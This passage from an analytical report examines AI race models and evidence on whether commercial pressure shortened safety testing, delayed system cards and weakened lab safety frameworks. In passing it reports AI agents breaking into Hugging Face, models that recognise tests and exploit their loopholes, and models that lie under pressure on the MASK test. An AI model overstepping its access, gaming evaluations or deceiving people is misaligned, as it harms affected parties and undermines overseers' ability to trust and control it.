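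L also has an upper limit, because a company can't lose more than it is worth. Once the damage exceeds everything a company owns, liability for further damage gives it no more reason to take care. Steven Shavell, an economist of law, analysed this problem in *The Judgment Proof Problem* (1986).

Companies may also underinvest in safety research that would benefit the whole industry. Suppose a $10 million project would save each of four labs $4 million in accident costs once its results were public. The industry would gain $6 million, but no single lab would pay for the project.

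However, outsiders share in the benefits of AI as well as the harm. Choi, Jeon and Menicucci (2026), in *AI Safety and Competition*, work out when a company without rivals would release a product at the best time for society. Its incentives are right if:

harm to others ÷ the company's own liability = benefit to consumers ÷ the company's profit

A company that doesn't pay for all the harm it causes isn't necessarily moving too fast, because consumers also benefit from the release. Suppose the company pays $1 of every $5 of harm and others bear the remaining $4. If consumers gain $4 for each $1 of profit, the company would release at the right time. If they gain only $2, it would release too early, and if they gain $10, it would release too late.

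### More rivals, less caution

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) sets out the best-known early model of an AI race. Several teams try to build the first powerful AI. Each team's score is its skill minus its level of precaution, and the highest score wins. Precaution ranges from 0 to 1, and the winner's level is also the probability that its AI is safe. Enmity measures how much a team minds losing, from 0, where a rival's victory is as good as its own, to 1, where a rival's victory is as bad as a disaster.

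If the teams know each other's skill, the leader can take some precautions before the runner-up finds it worthwhile to overtake by cutting its own. How much depends on Δ, the leader's advantage in skill:

precaution = Δ ÷ e, up to a maximum of 1

With a lead of 0.3 and an enmity of 1, precaution is 0.3 and the chance of a disaster is 70%. If enmity falls to 0.5, precaution doubles to 0.6 and the chance of a disaster drops to 40%. Companies may feel fairly little enmity towards each other. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021), which builds on this model, points out that a firm may prefer a rival's victory to a disaster that damages the wider economy.

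Extra teams usually make the race closer, which leaves the leader less room for caution. Information about teams' skills can also raise the risk. The table shows the average chance of a disaster when skills are spread evenly between 0 and 1 and enmity is 1.

| Number of teams | Nobody knows any team's skill, even their own | Everyone knows every team's skill |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | 50% | 67% |
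| 5 | 80% | 83% |

These percentages are high because, in the model, every precaution slows a team down and a single winner gets everything. They show the direction of each effect and aren't forecasts.

*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms racing to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning systems that match or surpass people at a wide range of mental work. Each firm divides scarce resources between speed and safety. In the model, when more firms share the same total resources, more of the total goes to speed, so AGI arrives sooner and is more likely to be catastrophic.

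When the number of firms exceeds a critical level, they keep racing to build AGI even though reaching it has a negative expected value for them. That level would depend on how much a firm stood to gain from success and lose from disaster. If a firm would gain 100 from success and lose 100 from disaster, the expected value would turn negative once additional rivals pushed the chance of disaster above 50%. If it would lose 300 from disaster, the threshold would be 25%.

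The two-lab example contains a similar trap. With L at 210, two fast labs each expect to lose 2, but one that switched to being careful would expect to lose 3. Leaving the race wouldn't protect a firm from a rival's disaster either, so firms "may as well participate", as Dziuda put it in a Harris School of Public Policy article (2026). Using the theory of investment timing, Tan (2025) finds in *The Suicide Region* that the race stops only if companies themselves bear enough of the losses from ruin to make waiting worthwhile.

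This reasoning could explain why some executives warn about AI, ask for regulation and still spend billions on building it. A rule that slows everyone can raise each firm's expected profit, so a company can support one without putting the public first. Bueno de Mesquita suggests reading some of the industry's calls for regulation this way.

A larger number of companies can also raise the risk, even if they don't compete. *The Unilateralist's Curse* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) explains why. Suppose five labs each develop the same dangerous model, and each has a 10% chance of wrongly judging it safe. If their mistakes are independent, the chance that at least one lab releases it is 1 − 0.9⁵, or about 41%. Labs that use similar tests would tend to make the same mistakes, which would bring the figure closer to 10%.

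### Waiting for a rival to go first

Competition can also make companies wait too long. In the main model of Choi and colleagues, two firms each have an AI product that may be unsafe. Each firm can release its product right away, which shows the market whether it is safe, or spend the first period on private tests that may give the wrong answer. A firm that releases early gains a lasting advantage in market share. But the two products tend to share the same flaws, as real models built with similar methods might, so one firm's release also gives the other evidence about its own product.

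If private tests are reliable, two competing firms learn little from releasing early and would earn more in total if both waited. But each may release early to avoid losing customers to the other. This motive is stronger when their products are similar, because similar products are more likely to both be safe, which is when beating a rival to market matters most. If each product has a 50% chance of being safe, both are safe 25% of the time when their risks are independent and 50% of the time when they share every flaw.

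If private tests are poor and the products are similar, a firm learns a lot by watching its rival's release go wrong. Each may then hope that the other goes first, and fewer firms release early than would maximise their joint profit. In some cases, it is stable for both firms to release early and also stable for both to wait. A firm then rushes only because it expects its rival to rush, which the paper attributes to "fear of missing out".

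The model assumes that a firm can prevent any further harm by withdrawing an unsafe product. This is more realistic for a faulty chatbot than for an AI model that thousands of people have already downloaded.

### Companies that build on someone else's model

Many AI products come from firms that pay a lab for access to its model. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) gives the example of competing travel agencies whose chatbots might give customers bad legal advice. Both the lab and the agencies can pay for extra safety training, but the agencies bear the cost of accidents.

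The lab may invest too little because it pays for the training before it negotiates its fee. Suppose $10 million of training would save the agencies $15 million. If the negotiation splits this saving evenly, the lab gets back only $7.5 million, so it has no reason to do the work.

The agencies generally invest more in safety than would maximise their industry's total profit, because an agency with fewer accidents has lower costs and can take customers from its competitors. In the two-lab race, the same wish to win business leads the labs to take more risk. Competition can push companies towards either speed or safety, depending on which helps them win customers.

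Tsoy covers only fairly minor accidents that more training data can reduce, not catastrophic risks. An agency has little reason to pay to prevent a catastrophe it would never be blamed for.

### Can rivals slow down together?

In the two-lab example, each lab chooses only once. Real companies can watch each other and change course, which sometimes lets them slow down without an enforceable agreement.

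*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that can speed up, slow down or pause at any time. Safety knowledge improves at a steady rate, but more slowly than the firms can advance. A disaster would end both firms' profits, and it can happen only while the more advanced firm is ahead of safety knowledge.

If the danger is low, the firms race. If it's high enough, racing isn't stable, because each firm would slow down in its own interest. At levels in between, racing and keeping pace with safety are both stable, and which one happens depends on what each firm expects the other to do.

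One result gives a sense of scale. Starting level with each other and with safety knowledge, both firms do better by keeping pace than by racing if the effective yearly chance of a disaster exceeds:

(1 − g) × growth in each firm's profits when both race

Here g is the speed of safety progress divided by the firms' top speed. If racing together raises each firm's profits by 10% a year and safety progresses at half the firms' top speed (g = 0.5), the threshold is 5% a year. But racing can persist above that threshold if each firm expects the other to race.

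*Racing to Ruin* looks at two rival firms that can't restart once they stop. If each sees immediately when the other stops, neither will go past a certain limit, because a firm that stops there knows its rival will notice and stop too. If they find out slowly enough, both may race until there is a disaster.

In this model, if each firm thinks its rival may be the type that never stops, and trust is low enough, every possible outcome ends in disaster. With moderate trust, better monitoring can initially do harm, because each firm waits for proof that the other has stopped before stopping itself.

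In Fudenberg and Koh's *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, secrecy makes slowing down harder, because a firm can build a lead before its rival finds out. This seems to contradict *Racing to the Precipice*, where information makes races more dangerous. But the teams in Armstrong's model learn about their rivals' skill and then choose only once, whereas Fudenberg and Koh's firms can see what their rivals do and respond.

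### How much of the pressure comes from the prize?

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) tries to measure the separate reasons AI labs move fast. In its model, three labs each choose how much of their computing capacity to spend on making their AI more capable. They start with an AI that can automate machine-learning engineering and work toward one that surpasses human scientists in every field. A catastrophe at one lab ruins all three.

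Gan asks how much one month's delay must reduce the danger before a lab will accept it. The danger here means the monthly chance of catastrophe added up over the whole period. For a racing lab, the required reduction is:

N × r + κ × (N − 1) × π

N is the number of labs, r is the monthly discount rate, κ is how much a head start improves a lab's odds of winning, and π is the prize's share of the industry's final value. With Gan's figures, the total is about 8.3% a month:

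- 0.25% comes from discounting, since money is worth more if it arrives sooner.
- 0.5% comes from shared hazard, since each lab counts only a third of the danger it adds.
- 7.5% comes from the contest for the prize.

A rule that set the same research share for every lab would be designed to maximize their combined payoff, so discounting would be the only reason to avoid delay. The table shows what happens when Gan removes each of the other pressures.

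| | Capacity spent on research | Chance of catastrophe |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Three labs racing | 50% | 75% |
| Speed doesn't affect who wins the prize | 0.33% | 12% |
| Each lab counts all the danger it adds | 3.1% | 33% |
| A common rule for all three | 0.06% | 6% |

The contest accounts for 91% of the gap between racing and the common rule if Gan removes it first, but only 39% if Gan removes shared hazard first. Neither percentage is the correct one, because the two pressures multiply each other.

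Gan calls the numbers illustrative, and they can't show how strong the contest is in reality. Gan assumes that racing labs spend half their capacity on research, then sets κ so that the model produces that result. The 75% chance of catastrophe comes from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group led by Daniel Kokotajlo. If Gan starts from 25% instead, the contest's share falls to 69% or 20%, depending on the order.

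The model also leaves out revenue from customers before the prize is won, so the common rule can cut research almost to zero without reducing the labs' sales. A real lab has to cover its expenses, and often needs a better AI model to keep its customers.

Gan differs from Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues on what one cautious company can achieve. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that rivals slow down when a firm makes a credible commitment to safety. In Gan's main case, if one lab cuts its research to the level of the common rule, the others slow only from 50% to 35%. The chance of catastrophe falls to 57%, a drop about a quarter as large as a rule for everyone would bring. Gan also finds that rivals may speed up in response to a small cut if the prize is small compared with what the labs would earn anyway.

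Competition also limits how much extra safety spending reduces risk. When Gan's model raises every lab's safety share from 5% to 25% of capacity, the labs increase their research share from 50% to 75%. The chance of catastrophe falls only to 54%, compared with 4% under a common rule with the same safety spending. Gan therefore expects that the White House Accord of September 2026, which covers safety controls but not speed, won't slow the race.

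### How people play race games

In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) paid people to play a simple online race in pairs, acting as companies developing a technology. They analysed the choices of 338 participants.

In each round, each of the two players chose either Safe, which moved them one step, or Unsafe, which moved them one and a half steps and gave a larger immediate reward. The game lasted at least five rounds, and each extra round had a 20% chance of being the last. The player ahead at the end won 100 points, or the two split the prize if they were level. A winner could then suffer a setback and lose everything. The probability of a setback rose with the winner's share of Unsafe choices, up to a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group.

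In an average game of nine rounds with the 90% maximum, two players who always chose Safe would get 59 points each, while two who always chose Unsafe could expect about 7 each. But a player who chose Unsafe just once against an always-Safe rival could expect about 99, because a lead of half a step was enough to win. Players therefore had good reason to take at least a little risk, and they often chose Unsafe in all three groups.

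The researchers had predicted that players would play more safely with the 90% maximum than with the 60% maximum, but the two groups behaved almost identically. Players' general attitudes to risk, which the researchers measured before the game, didn't predict their choices either.

The researchers then looked for other patterns. When the players were level and a player had just chosen Safe, that player's odds of choosing Unsafe next were 80% to 90% higher if the rival had just chosen Unsafe. This was the most consistent result.

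The evidence that falling behind makes players take more risk is weaker than the paper's title suggests. When both players had just chosen Safe, each step a player was ahead lowered their odds of choosing Unsafe by about a quarter, but this effect was statistically significant in only one of the two fullest analyses. Among players who had just chosen Unsafe while their rival chose Safe, those further ahead were, if anything, slightly more likely to choose Unsafe again.

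Every participant had a rival, so the experiment can't show whether competition itself made people less careful. Fernández Domingos and Han cite earlier tournament experiments, in which people often took more risks when they were unlikely to win or when the winner got more of the prize. In their own game, a setback hurt only the player who suffered it, while an AI disaster could hurt everyone. The players were also members of the public making quick choices for small sums.

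Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues (2025) drew on 43 sessions of Intelligence Rising, a longer role-playing game in which people act as the leaders of AI companies and governments. Facilitators reported that races tended to destabilise play and that cooperation between countries was crucial to avoiding catastrophe. The facilitators were relying on memory, had no comparison group, and had designed or run the game themselves.

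Language models cost less than human players but are not yet a reliable substitute for them. *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026) tested seven models in a similar race. Models could recall the rules well but still track the state of the game or calculate expected payoffs poorly. Presenting the same game differently could also change their choices.

### Do the models describe real companies?

Many of these results depend on a large advantage for whoever comes first. In the two-lab example, suppose a lone fast lab wins 60% of the time instead of 80%, with L still at 100. Against a careful rival, a lab now gets 44 by going fast and 47 by being careful. Being careful is also better against a fast rival, so both labs choose caution.

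So far, the AI market looks more like this gentler race. OpenAI and Anthropic both have large revenues, and the stall in OpenAI's sales this autumn suggests that an early lead doesn't last by itself. Companies may still expect a much bigger prize later. *The AGI Windfall Mirage*, a commentator's essay, notes that SpaceX's prospectus describes a potential market of $28.5 trillion, about 80% of it in business applications. The world market for software and information technology is only $5 trillion to $6 trillion. The essay argues that no such windfall is coming, but executives who expect one will still race for it.

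The models' assumption that safety only slows a company down may also be wrong. An AI system that leaks data or invents facts is a worse product, so fixing it can pay for itself. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) makes this point and concludes that fierce competition should encourage a lot of spending on many kinds of safety. It also argues that AI companies neglect rare catastrophes. Customers notice a chatbot's everyday mistakes, but they can't easily tell whether its developer has reduced the chance of a disaster from 2% to 1%.

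Nobody appears to have fitted any of these models to AI labs' actual decisions. The International AI Safety Report (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes evidence about AI's risks as slow to emerge and hard to assess. So, unlike the labs in the example, a real lab deciding on a release doesn't know p. A lab that believes the danger is tiny would go fast even without a rival.

Older industries offer some quantitative evidence. In *Profitability and Product Quality* (1990), Nancy Rose found that less profitable American airlines tended to have more accidents, especially among smaller carriers. In *Customer-Driven Misconduct* (2013), Bennett, Pierce and colleagues studied 28 million vehicle emissions tests. Garages with more local competitors passed more of the cars they tested and were more likely to lose customers whose cars they failed. An AI lab faces a different temptation, since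 it runs many of the tests on its own models and decides when to stop testing.

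## Has commercial pressure changed how models are tested and released?

A lab that decides for itself when to stop testing could stop early to protect its sales, but a short test just before a rival's launch doesn't prove that it did. A case is good evidence of commercial pressure if the company changed a safety decision or its rules for making one, there is a documented commercial motive (such as fear of losing revenue or falling behind a rival), and no other explanation fits better.

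Explanations other than commercial pressure often fit well. Suppose a lab cuts its testing from eight weeks to two. If software now does overnight what used to take people six weeks, the testing may be as thorough as before. The lab may also have dropped an old test after concluding that it didn't measure anything dangerous, or its testers may have left faster than it could replace them.

A company's own admission is the best evidence of its motive, since companies rarely invent reasons that embarrass them. Unnamed employees may know a lot, but readers can't judge why they are talking. Claims in a lawsuit need the most caution until a court has heard the evidence, because one side's lawyers choose what to include.

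### Staff and compute for safety

No frontier developer appears to publish the share of its staff or compute that goes to safety. Even Anthropic's prospectus combines training, research and the company's own use of Claude in one figure. The 5% safety share in Gan's race model is an assumption.

Published research is a rough measure of how much safety work is done. In *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress* (2024), Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and colleagues estimated that 1% to 3% of AI papers concern safety, and called on companies to spend at least a third of their AI research budgets on safety and ethical use. Delaney, Guest and Williams (2024) counted 80 papers on safe AI development that Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI published between January 2022 and July 2024. These counts miss any research a lab keeps secret and most of the testing its staff do before a release.

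The share also depends on what counts as safety. A hypothetical lab with 1,000 technical staff might have 30 people studying how to control future AI systems, 50 testing for dangerous abilities, 120 building filters against misuse and 100 protecting the company from hackers. The lab could truthfully report a safety share of 3% or 30%. Filters also protect the brand, and security staff guard trade secrets, so a company would pay for much of this work even if it cared only about profit.

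OpenAI's 2023 pledge of compute to Jan Leike's "Superalignment" team was unusually specific. The company promised 20% of what it had "secured to date", over four years, and the words "to date" matter because it was growing so fast. Sarah Friar, its finance chief, later put its computing capacity at about 0.2 gigawatts in 2023 and 1.9 gigawatts in 2025. If the pledge meant a fifth of the 2023 capacity, its share of the total in 2025 would have been:

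20% × 0.2 ÷ 1.9 ≈ 2%

Fortune's unnamed sources said the team never got what OpenAI had promised. They also said the company's leaders repeatedly turned down the team's requests for chips and never explained how to calculate the promised amount. Leike's public complaint about "shiny products" suggests a commercial motive. But AI companies were short of chips for almost everything at the time, and nobody has published records showing which projects got the chips the team was denied.

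OpenAI broke up the team in May 2024, after Leike and his co-leader, Ilya Sutskever, had resigned. It closed Miles Brundage's advisory team when he left that October. Platformer reported in February 2026 that OpenAI had also disbanded its Mission Alignment team, which had six or seven members. The company called this a routine reorganisation and moved the staff to other teams. Around the same time, it was hiring a new head of preparedness at a salary of $555,000. Small safety teams don't last long at OpenAI, but their closure doesn't show how much safety work the company does, because the same people may continue it on other teams.

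The motive is much clearer in an older case at Microsoft. In October 2022 the company cut its ethics and society team from about 30 people to seven, moving most of them to other groups. In a recording that Platformer obtained, John Montgomery, a vice-president, told the team that the chief executive and chief technology officer were pressing hard to take OpenAI's newest models and "move them into customers hands at a very high speed". He said the team's work was evolving and wouldn't disappear. Microsoft laid off the remaining members in March 2023, during company-wide cuts, and said it had been adding responsible AI staff to its product teams.

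OpenAI has recently accepted a large cost for safety. In July 2026, its agents broke into Hugging Face, a site where developers share models. The following month, the company wrote in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that the incident and early evidence about its Astra model's hacking abilities had made stronger safeguards more urgent. OpenAI's most capable training runs must now use a monitoring system that adds about 20% to their compute, or about $200 million for a $1 billion run, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*. OpenAI also paused some training, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026).

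### Testing time at OpenAI

OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023 after about six months of preparation, which included both testing the model and training it to behave better.

OpenAI released GPT-4o on 13 May 2024, one day before Google's annual developer conference. In July, The Washington Post reported that OpenAI had squeezed the tests for catastrophic risks into a single week. An unnamed person said the company had planned the launch party before knowing whether the model was safe to release. A member of the testing team admitted that the schedule had been tight but said the team had completed the tests. An OpenAI spokesperson said the company "didn't cut corners" but acknowledged that the launch had been stressful for staff.

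In September 2024 The Wall Street Journal added that OpenAI's leaders had wanted to launch before Google's event. Its sources said that safety staff had worked 20-hour days and had no time to double-check their results. They also said that a later analysis found the model more persuasive than OpenAI's internal standards allowed. OpenAI's August safety report rated the model's persuasiveness a "medium" risk, the highest level its rules permitted for release, so a longer test would probably have led to the same decision.

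In August 2025, the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who died by suicide, alleged in court that OpenAI had cut months of planned safety testing to one week to beat Google. OpenAI denied responsibility for his death. The allegation closely resembles the earlier press reports, so it shouldn't count as independent confirmation of them.

In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that testers of OpenAI's models, who once had months, now had days. The report cited eight people, according to Investing.com's summary, *OpenAI cuts back on AI model safety testing* (2025). One current tester called the shorter schedule "reckless", according to City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in ‘reckless’ AI push*. Another person told the Financial Times that some of GPT-4's dangerous abilities were found only two months into testing. A week of tests could easily miss such abilities. METR, a non-profit that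 evaluates frontier models, supported part of the account under its own name, writing that it had tested OpenAI's o3 model in a relatively short time.

OpenAI replied that automation had made its tests more efficient. Johannes Heidecke, its head of safety systems, said the company had struck "a good balance" between speed and thoroughness, according to The Decoder. Four days after the Financial Times story, OpenAI wrote in *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) that it could now improve models more often, sometimes without a major new training run, and needed automated tests to keep up with this "faster cadence".

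That explanation is partly convincing, because a small update to a model that staff have already studied should need less testing than a completely new one. But OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* describes the automated tests as measuring "proxies" for dangerous abilities. To check those results, OpenAI may bring in experts or run laboratory studies, which software can't speed up much. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group, a committee of its safety leaders, decides whether a model needs this slower work. Automation could explain most of the time saved. Outsiders can't tell how much of the rest was due to competition without knowing how often the group asked for the slower tests.

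The length of testing before a release has also become a worse measure of a developer's care. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November 2026, describes safeguards at three stages: research, internal use and public release. Tests that begin during development can shorten the final stage without making the testing less thorough. An extra month of testing also won't reveal much about a model that behaves well only during tests, and Bengio and colleagues found that models increasingly distinguish tests from real use and exploit loopholes in the tests.

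### Reports that came after the model

A system card, or model card, is a developer's report on a model's tests, abilities and risks. In 2023 the leading American companies promised the White House they would publish such reports for all significant new models. In 2025 several of them released models weeks before publishing the reports, or published no report at all.

| Model | Release | Safety report |
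| --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI's deep research | 2 February 2025 | About three weeks later |
| Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro | 25 March 2025 | About three weeks later |
| OpenAI's GPT-4.1 | 14 April 2025 | None |
| xAI's Grok 4 | 9 July 2025 | About six weeks later |

Google said the first version of Gemini 2.5 Pro was experimental and that the model card would come with the full release. But the public could already use it, so calling it experimental did not reduce the risk of misuse. The first model card had little detail, and Google expanded it later the same month. In August 2025, 60 British politicians signed a letter accusing Google of breaking its safety promises, which Google denied.

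OpenAI said GPT-4.1 needed no safety report because it wasn't a frontier model. The next day it promised to "continue to publish" its findings with every frontier release, citing deep research as an example. It had published that report three weeks after the first customers, on a $200-a-month plan, got access, though in time for the wider release. Dan Hendrycks, a safety adviser to xAI, said the company had tested Grok 4 for dangerous abilities, but researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic criticised xAI for publishing nothing about its tests.

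A company that has already done the tests saves very little money by publishing the report late. The report is more likely late because the company set the launch date first and didn't let an unfinished document delay it. Competition could be why the date was fixed, but no admission or leaked document appears to show this for any of the four models.

Publication is no longer purely voluntary, because California's SB 53 also requires large developers to publish a report by the time they release a new frontier model. The penalty for a violation is up to $1 million, an amount Anthropic earned about every eight minutes in the third quarter of 2026. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* describes how the company plans to comply with that law and the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI.

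Companies still decide when an update is important enough for a new report. Gallagher's *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* is based on monitoring by the campaign group The Midas Project, and its main example is Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think. On 12 February 2026 Google released an updated version that scored 84.6% on a difficult reasoning test, compared with 31.1% for Gemini 3 Pro. Google's own rules call for new evaluations after "a material increase in performance".

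A Google spokesperson told the group that Deep Think ran on Gemini 3 Pro, so the old evaluations applied, and later added that Google had done extra safety tests. A week after the update, Google released Gemini 3.1 Pro with its own model card. Gallagher infers that Deep Think had been running on the new model since the update. If so, people used the new model for a week when the only safety report available was for its predecessor.

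### Promises that depend on rivals

A developer's safety framework could stop commercial pressure from affecting a release, because executives set the rules before they know what they would give up by following them. But the two best-known frameworks now take some account of what rivals do.

| | Earlier rule | Later rule |
| --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI, 2023 and 2025 | Release a model only if its risk after safeguards is "medium" or lower | Release a high-risk model only with safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" severe harm, but OpenAI may change its requirements if a rival releases such a model without comparable ones |
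| Anthropic, before and after February 2026 | Don't train or deploy dangerous models without safeguards that keep risks "below acceptable levels" | Delay as needed if Anthropic has a significant lead, or if all its close rivals have strong safeguards and it must catch up with them |

OpenAI published the first version of its framework, *Preparedness Framework (Beta)*, in 2023. A clause from April 2025 lets the company lower its requirements if a rival has released or developed an unprotected model. OpenAI argued that such a model would raise the danger for everyone and limit how much its own safeguards could achieve, since someone who wanted help with a cyberattack could use the rival's model instead. OpenAI must first confirm that this has happened, judge that lowering its requirements wouldn't meaningfully increase the overall risk, and announce the change publicly. It must also keep its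 own safeguards stronger than the rival's.

Max Tegmark, who leads the Future of Life Institute, responded that the race to the bottom was speeding up, as Fortune (2025) reported. OpenAI's conditions prevent its standards from falling below those of its least careful competitor, but they could let that competitor determine how far OpenAI's standards fall. OpenAI doesn't appear to have announced any use of the clause.

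The same revision removed persuasion from the dangers OpenAI's framework tracks. OpenAI said that persuasion didn't fit its definition of severe harm and that it would deal with manipulation through its usage rules. Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, found this unconvincing because the framework's first version had considered a model that could persuade almost anyone to act against their interests. Persuasion was also the category in which GPT-4o had come closest to the limit. Removing it made future releases easier, but no public evidence shows that this was OpenAI's reason.

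Anthropic's earlier promise always had an escape clause in a footnote, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, a review by Williams and Freund for the research group GovAI. At first the clause applied only in an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless developer being about to cause a global catastrophe. In 2024 Anthropic widened it to cover any rival that was about to pass a danger threshold without equivalent safeguards. Many people still believed that the company had committed itself to pausing, and Williams and Freund say that Anthropic failed to correct them.

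Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect on 24 February, makes some of the company's commitments depend on what its rivals do. The company now promises certain safeguards regardless of its rivals, and recommends stronger ones for the whole industry. It has promised to delay a highly capable model only in the situations shown in the table, so it has no duty to wait if it is in a close race with a careless rival.

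Anthropic (2026) gave three reasons. First, it was finding it hard to tell whether a model had crossed a danger threshold, because its quick biology tests could no longer show that the risk was low but didn't prove it was high either. Second, the US government had turned towards competitiveness and growth. Third, some of the safeguards it might need were impossible for one company to provide. For example, RAND, a research institute, considers protection against the most capable spy agencies "currently not possible".

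Anthropic's executives were more direct about competition. Jared Kaplan, the chief science officer, told TIME that unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", as PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* reported. Holden Karnofsky, who led work on the new policy, wrote that the old one had created "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems lack relevant capabilities". He didn't believe this had led Anthropic to make unreasonable judgements, but his account is unusually frank about how a burdensome rule can bias the tests that trigger it.

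Unclear thresholds and impossible safeguards might justify rewriting the old requirements, but only the argument about rivals explains why Anthropic should be free to continue training when it can't meet those requirements. Anthropic presents this as a safety argument, saying the least careful developers would take the lead if it stopped. A company that stopped would also lose customers, and Anthropic acknowledges in the policy that safety work can conflict with "immediate competitive and commercial priorities". Safety and commercial motives both favor continuing, so outsiders can't easily separate them.

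Critics mostly objected to the broken promise. Mowshowitz wrote in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many people had relied on the promise when making important decisions. Tegmark argued in Axios' *Safety guardrails loosen as AI rivalries grows* that the companies had created the race themselves by resisting regulation for years, and that Anthropic was "the most striking" case because it had talked so much about safety.

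Williams and Freund also reacted badly at first, then came to prefer the new policy. They had doubted that Anthropic would ever really pause, and thought a weaker promise made honestly was better than a stronger one the company would evade. They also valued the new risk reports, which cover some models that only Anthropic's staff can use. If the company relies on rivals' behaviour to justify a risky decision, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must both approve the report. But Williams and Freund worry that other developers will copy the weaker promise without the extra openness.

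Anthropic has revised its *Responsible Scaling Policy* several times since. In April 2026 it added that it would "strongly consider pausing" even outside the situations the policy lists, though it described the change as mostly a clarification. The July version lets Anthropic restrict fully unredacted risk reports to as few as 200 employees. It had previously promised them to all staff with regular clearance, but said some of the information was too sensitive to share that widely in a fast-growing workforce.

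The policy's change log records an earlier revision, made on 14 May 2025, after which Anthropic's security standard no longer had to stop theft by sophisticated insiders. The timing is suspicious because eight days later Anthropic released Claude Opus 4, the first model for which it had activated that standard. Anthropic said these insiders hardly affected the risks in question. It may have noticed the problem while preparing the release, but the revision also made the standard easier to meet.

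### Who decides whether a company has kept its rules?

A company can also keep the wording of its safety framework but interpret it leniently. In February 2026 OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, the first model it treated as having "High" ability in cybersecurity. When a model reaches that level in any tracked category, OpenAI's framework calls for a report on safeguards against misalignment, in which a model pursues harmful goals of its own. OpenAI said the wording was ambiguous and that the rule applied only to models that could also act independently for long periods.

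The text partly supports OpenAI's reading, because the rule appears in a table beside "Long-range Autonomy", under the heading "Potential response". But the sentence itself doesn't mention autonomy as a condition. According to Gallagher, Mowshowitz and Steven Adler, a former OpenAI researcher, thought the sentence was clear. OpenAI also said it had no robust way to measure long-range autonomy, so under its own reading it couldn't reliably tell when the rule applied.

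xAI had a rule with a number in it. Its August 2025 framework barred the release of any model that lied more than half the time on a test called MASK, which measures whether models will contradict their own beliefs under pressure. About a week later, xAI released Grok Code Fast 1, which had a score of 71.9%. The company said the limit didn't apply to a model meant for coding. It later released Grok 4.1 Thinking at 49%, just inside the limit.

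SB 53 requires large developers to publish a framework and follow it, which gives them a reason to put less in it. Anthropic wrote a separate, vaguer document to meet this requirement, the Frontier Compliance Framework, and kept its more detailed promises in its voluntary policy. Gallagher argues that an auditor would find Anthropic in compliance because the document is so easy to comply with. OpenAI also has a separate legal document. Keeping two documents could allow for stronger voluntary promises, since a company might otherwise hesitate to promise more than the law requires. But the company can weaken those promises whenever they become inconvenient.

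### Grades from outside

Several organisations grade the companies' safety practices. The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for stricter rules, collects evidence from public documents and a questionnaire but leaves independent experts to grade each company in six areas. Its July 2025 index covered seven companies, and the December edition covered eight, using 35 indicators.

| Company | July 2025 | December 2025 |
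| --- | --- | --- |
| Anthropic | C+ | C+ |
| OpenAI | C | C+ |
| Google DeepMind | C− | C |
| xAI | D | D |

*Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025), from the French non-profit SaferAI, scored 12 of the companies' frameworks against 65 criteria from established risk management, as practised in fields like aviation and nuclear power. Scores ranged from 8% to 35%. A company that combined the best features of all 12 would still have reached only 52%, so the low scores are not only due to some companies lagging behind others.

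The Foundation Model Transparency Index, run by researchers at Stanford and other universities, measures how much companies disclose about their models. The average score fell from 58 out of 100 in 2024 to about 41 in 2025. The researchers changed the indicators and the set of companies, which probably accounts for some of the drop.

These methods reward companies that publish more, and can't detect when a company quietly ignores a promise. The 2025 grades came before Anthropic dropped its pledge. Bengio and colleagues give no grades for 2026, but note that 12 companies published or updated frameworks in 2025 and that most risk management remains voluntary. OpenAI and Google DeepMind improved their grades in the same year that critics accused them of rushing tests and publishing late. A company may easily improve its grade while rushing its tests, since writing a better policy doesn't delay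 a launch.

None of these gradings is designed to establish why a company scores badly. A low grade could result from commercial pressure, inexperience or a sincere belief that the danger is small.

### How many cases are good evidence?

The table applies the opening test to the main cases. "Public record" means the facts are clear from dates or documents but the company hasn't admitted a commercial motive.

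| Case | Evidence | Commercial motive documented? | Another explanation | Meets the test? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Microsoft shrinks its ethics team, 2022 | Leaked recording of an executive | Yes | None for the 2022 transfers | Yes |
| OpenAI's 20% compute pledge | Unnamed sources and Leike | Partly | General shortage of chips | No |
| OpenAI closes safety teams, 2024–26 | Confirmed by the company | No | Resignations, reorganisation | No |
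| One week of tests for GPT-4o, 2024 | Unnamed sources; also alleged in court | Yes, by the sources | None that explains the deadline | Yes, if the sources are right |
| Shorter testing at OpenAI, 2025 | Unnamed sources | Partly | Automation, smaller updates | No |
| Late or missing reports, 2025 | Public record | No | Poor planning, narrow definitions | No |
| OpenAI's rival clause, 2025 | Admitted by the company | No | Safeguards do less good if a rival has none | No |
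| xAI's MASK limit, 2025 | Public record | No | A limit not meant for coding models | No |
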